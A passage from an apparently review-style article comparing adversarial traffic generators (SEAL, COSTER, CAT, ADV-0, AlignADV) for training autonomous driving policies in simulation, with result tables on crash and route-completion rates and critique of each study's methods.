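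How the researchers chose the final cars raises another doubt. Long training against attacks can teach a car to stop, so they saved several versions of each car and reported the one with the lowest collision rate among those that completed more than 30% of the route on average. But the attacks usually begin after 30% of the route, so a car that stopped just before the danger could still meet this threshold. The overall score, which includes route completion, rose from 0.525 to 0.898, so widespread stopping does not explain the results. If the cars still could not detect a vehicle at the side, though, they probably learned safer speeds or timing for these situations rather than how to spot a threat.

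### Tests on recorded high-risk scenes

A car trained against one generator has an advantage in scenes from that generator. *SEAL* (Stoler, Navarro and colleagues, 2024) therefore also tested its cars on unmodified recordings, including a set of high-risk scenes from the Waymo data.

SEAL starts from the paths that DenseTNT proposes for the adversary. A neural network scores each path by how close it will bring the two cars and how far it will make the tested car depart from its previous driving, so an attack that forces a swerve can score well without a crash. Shortly before the moment of greatest danger, a second network takes over and chooses from a set of short manoeuvres, or skills, in response to the tested car. Stoler and colleagues call these skills human-like, but learned them from a rule-based driver in the MetaDrive simulator.

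Kim and Choi later ran a similar experiment, also in MetaDrive, and selected high-risk scenes with the same scoring method. In the table, GOOSE is an adversary trained by reinforcement learning. Each cell gives the share of high-risk recorded scenes that the car completed, the share in which it crashed and the share in which it left the road.

| Car trained against | SEAL study | COSTER study |
|---|---|---|
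| No adversary | 28% / 38% / 33% | 30% / 32% / 32% |
| GOOSE | 19% / 42% / 36% | – |
| CAT | 24% / 38% / 37% | 29% / 33% / 34% |
| Adv-BMT | – | 26% / 38% / 36% |
| SEAL | 38% / 29% / 33% | 35% / 27% / 30% |
| COSTER, one path per scene | – | 38% / 24% / 31% |
| COSTER, five paths per scene | – | 41% / 22% / 30% |

Both groups found that training against SEAL helped in these scenes and training against CAT did not. Their agreement is better evidence than either result alone, particularly since Kim and Choi had no reason to favour SEAL.

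Collision rates can leave out part of the harm. On ordinary recorded scenes in the SEAL study, cars trained against CAT and cars trained against SEAL each crashed in 15% of runs, compared with 21% for cars trained without an adversary. But the CAT-trained cars left the road in 36% of runs, compared with 27% for the SEAL-trained cars. The CAT-trained cars may have learned to leave the road to escape aggressive attacks, although the study did not test this.

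It is harder to say that plausibility caused the gains. SEAL simultaneously changed how it scored attacks, whether the adversary could react, and how the adversary drove. COSTER's adversaries stay on the road far more often than Adv-BMT's, but their collisions also vary much more in angle and speed. Kim and Choi's two hybrids could have helped separate these effects, but they did not train cars on them. Their headline 31% fall in collisions is for the five-path version, relative to using no adversary. With one path per scene, the fall is 25%.

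The cars in these experiments drove poorly, so attacks that help them may not help mature driving software. In the SEAL study, the best of the trained cars completed 38% of the high-risk scenes, while a car that replayed the recorded human path completed 97%.

### Less likely attacks that trained better cars

*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) presents ADV-0, in which the adversary tries to lower the tested car's entire reward, including its progress along the route. A traffic model proposes several paths Y for the adversary, and the program picks one with probability

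$$P(Y_k)=\frac{\exp(-\hat J(Y_k)/\tau)}{\sum_j\exp(-\hat J(Y_j)/\tau)}$$

where Ĵ is the reward that the tested car would be likely to earn against that path, estimated from its recent driving. When τ is close to zero, the program almost always picks the worst path for the car. It also keeps fine-tuning the traffic model on pairs of paths, much as SAGE does, so that the attacks follow the car's weaknesses as it improves.

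The study trained cars with six reinforcement-learning algorithms and tested each in recorded traffic and against four kinds of attack. The table gives average crash rates.

| Car trained against | Recorded traffic | Average of all five tests |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic only | 20.9% | 32.0% |
| Rule-based attacks | 20.1% | 28.7% |
| CAT | 18.3% | 27.9% |
| ADV-0 without fine-tuning | 16.7% | 25.8% |
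| ADV-0 | 15.9% | 24.0% |

In this study every kind of attack helped, even the rule-based ones, which had the highest kinematic penalty in the SAGE comparison. CAT also helped, contrary to the results on high-risk scenes in the other two studies. ADV-0's attacks were less likely under the traffic model than CAT's, yet cars trained against them performed better. Plausibility, in the sense of resemblance to ordinary traffic, therefore cannot explain this gain. ADV-0's broader goal and its continual adjustment to the car are more likely causes.

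Cars learned most at τ = 0.1. They learned less when τ was close to zero and the attacks were most aggressive, probably because these attacks overwhelmed them early in training. They also learned less at τ = 5, where the attacks were close to random. This fits Mei and colleagues' argument that a training scene should be hard but manageable.

The paper also offers a theoretical reason to keep attacks close to the traffic model:

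$$J_{\mathrm{real}}\ge J_{\mathrm{adv}}-\frac{\gamma V_{\max}\sqrt2}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{KL}]}$$

J_real and J_adv are the car's expected returns in real traffic and against the adversary, V_max is the highest value any state can have, γ is the discount factor, and KL measures how far the adversary departs from the traffic model. The result assumes that real traffic is close to that model. The guarantee is very weak. With γ at 0.99 and KL of only 0.01, the formula subtracts 14 times V_max, which leaves no useful lower limit on safety.

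### Matching attacks to the car's ability

Mei and colleagues apply their argument in a system called AlignADV. They let a rule-based expert drive in the tested car's place and fine-tune the adversary to prefer dangerous attacks that the expert can survive. Their definition of a solvable scene is similar in principle to FREA's feasible region, but the preferences depend on one expert, so the generator may learn to avoid scenes that only a better or different driver could solve.

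A second network predicts how likely the tested car, at its current stage of training, is to succeed in each scene. It uses the scene and a summary of the car's behaviour, which Mei and colleagues call a behavioural fingerprint. The program then favours scenes that target the car's current weaknesses, without first simulating every scene.

AlignADV needed up to 40.6% fewer training steps than the baseline methods and produced cars with lower collision rates in both normal and adversarial traffic. The reduction in training steps comes from the whole system, so it does not measure how much the expert's filter contributed. Choosing scenes to suit the learner could speed up training even if the attacks were no more solvable than before.

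### Real crashes and physical cars

All of these training results come from simulation, and the closest they get to real danger is recorded high-risk traffic. ADV-0 tests cars on Waymo scenes with very short times to collision, narrow gaps, violent movements or rare paths. With reactive traffic, cars trained with ADV-0 had near misses in 63% of these scenes, compared with 83% for cars trained with CAT, 74% for those trained with rule-based attacks and 90% for those trained on recorded traffic alone. Near misses exclude collisions, so a car could also lower its figure by crashing. A human driver had usually come through these scenes safely.

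RCG used videos of real accidents to choose an adversary's path, and Feng and colleagues drove a physical car among simulated traffic to estimate its crash rate. Neither experiment shows whether training a car against plausible attacks would help it avoid more crashes on real roads.
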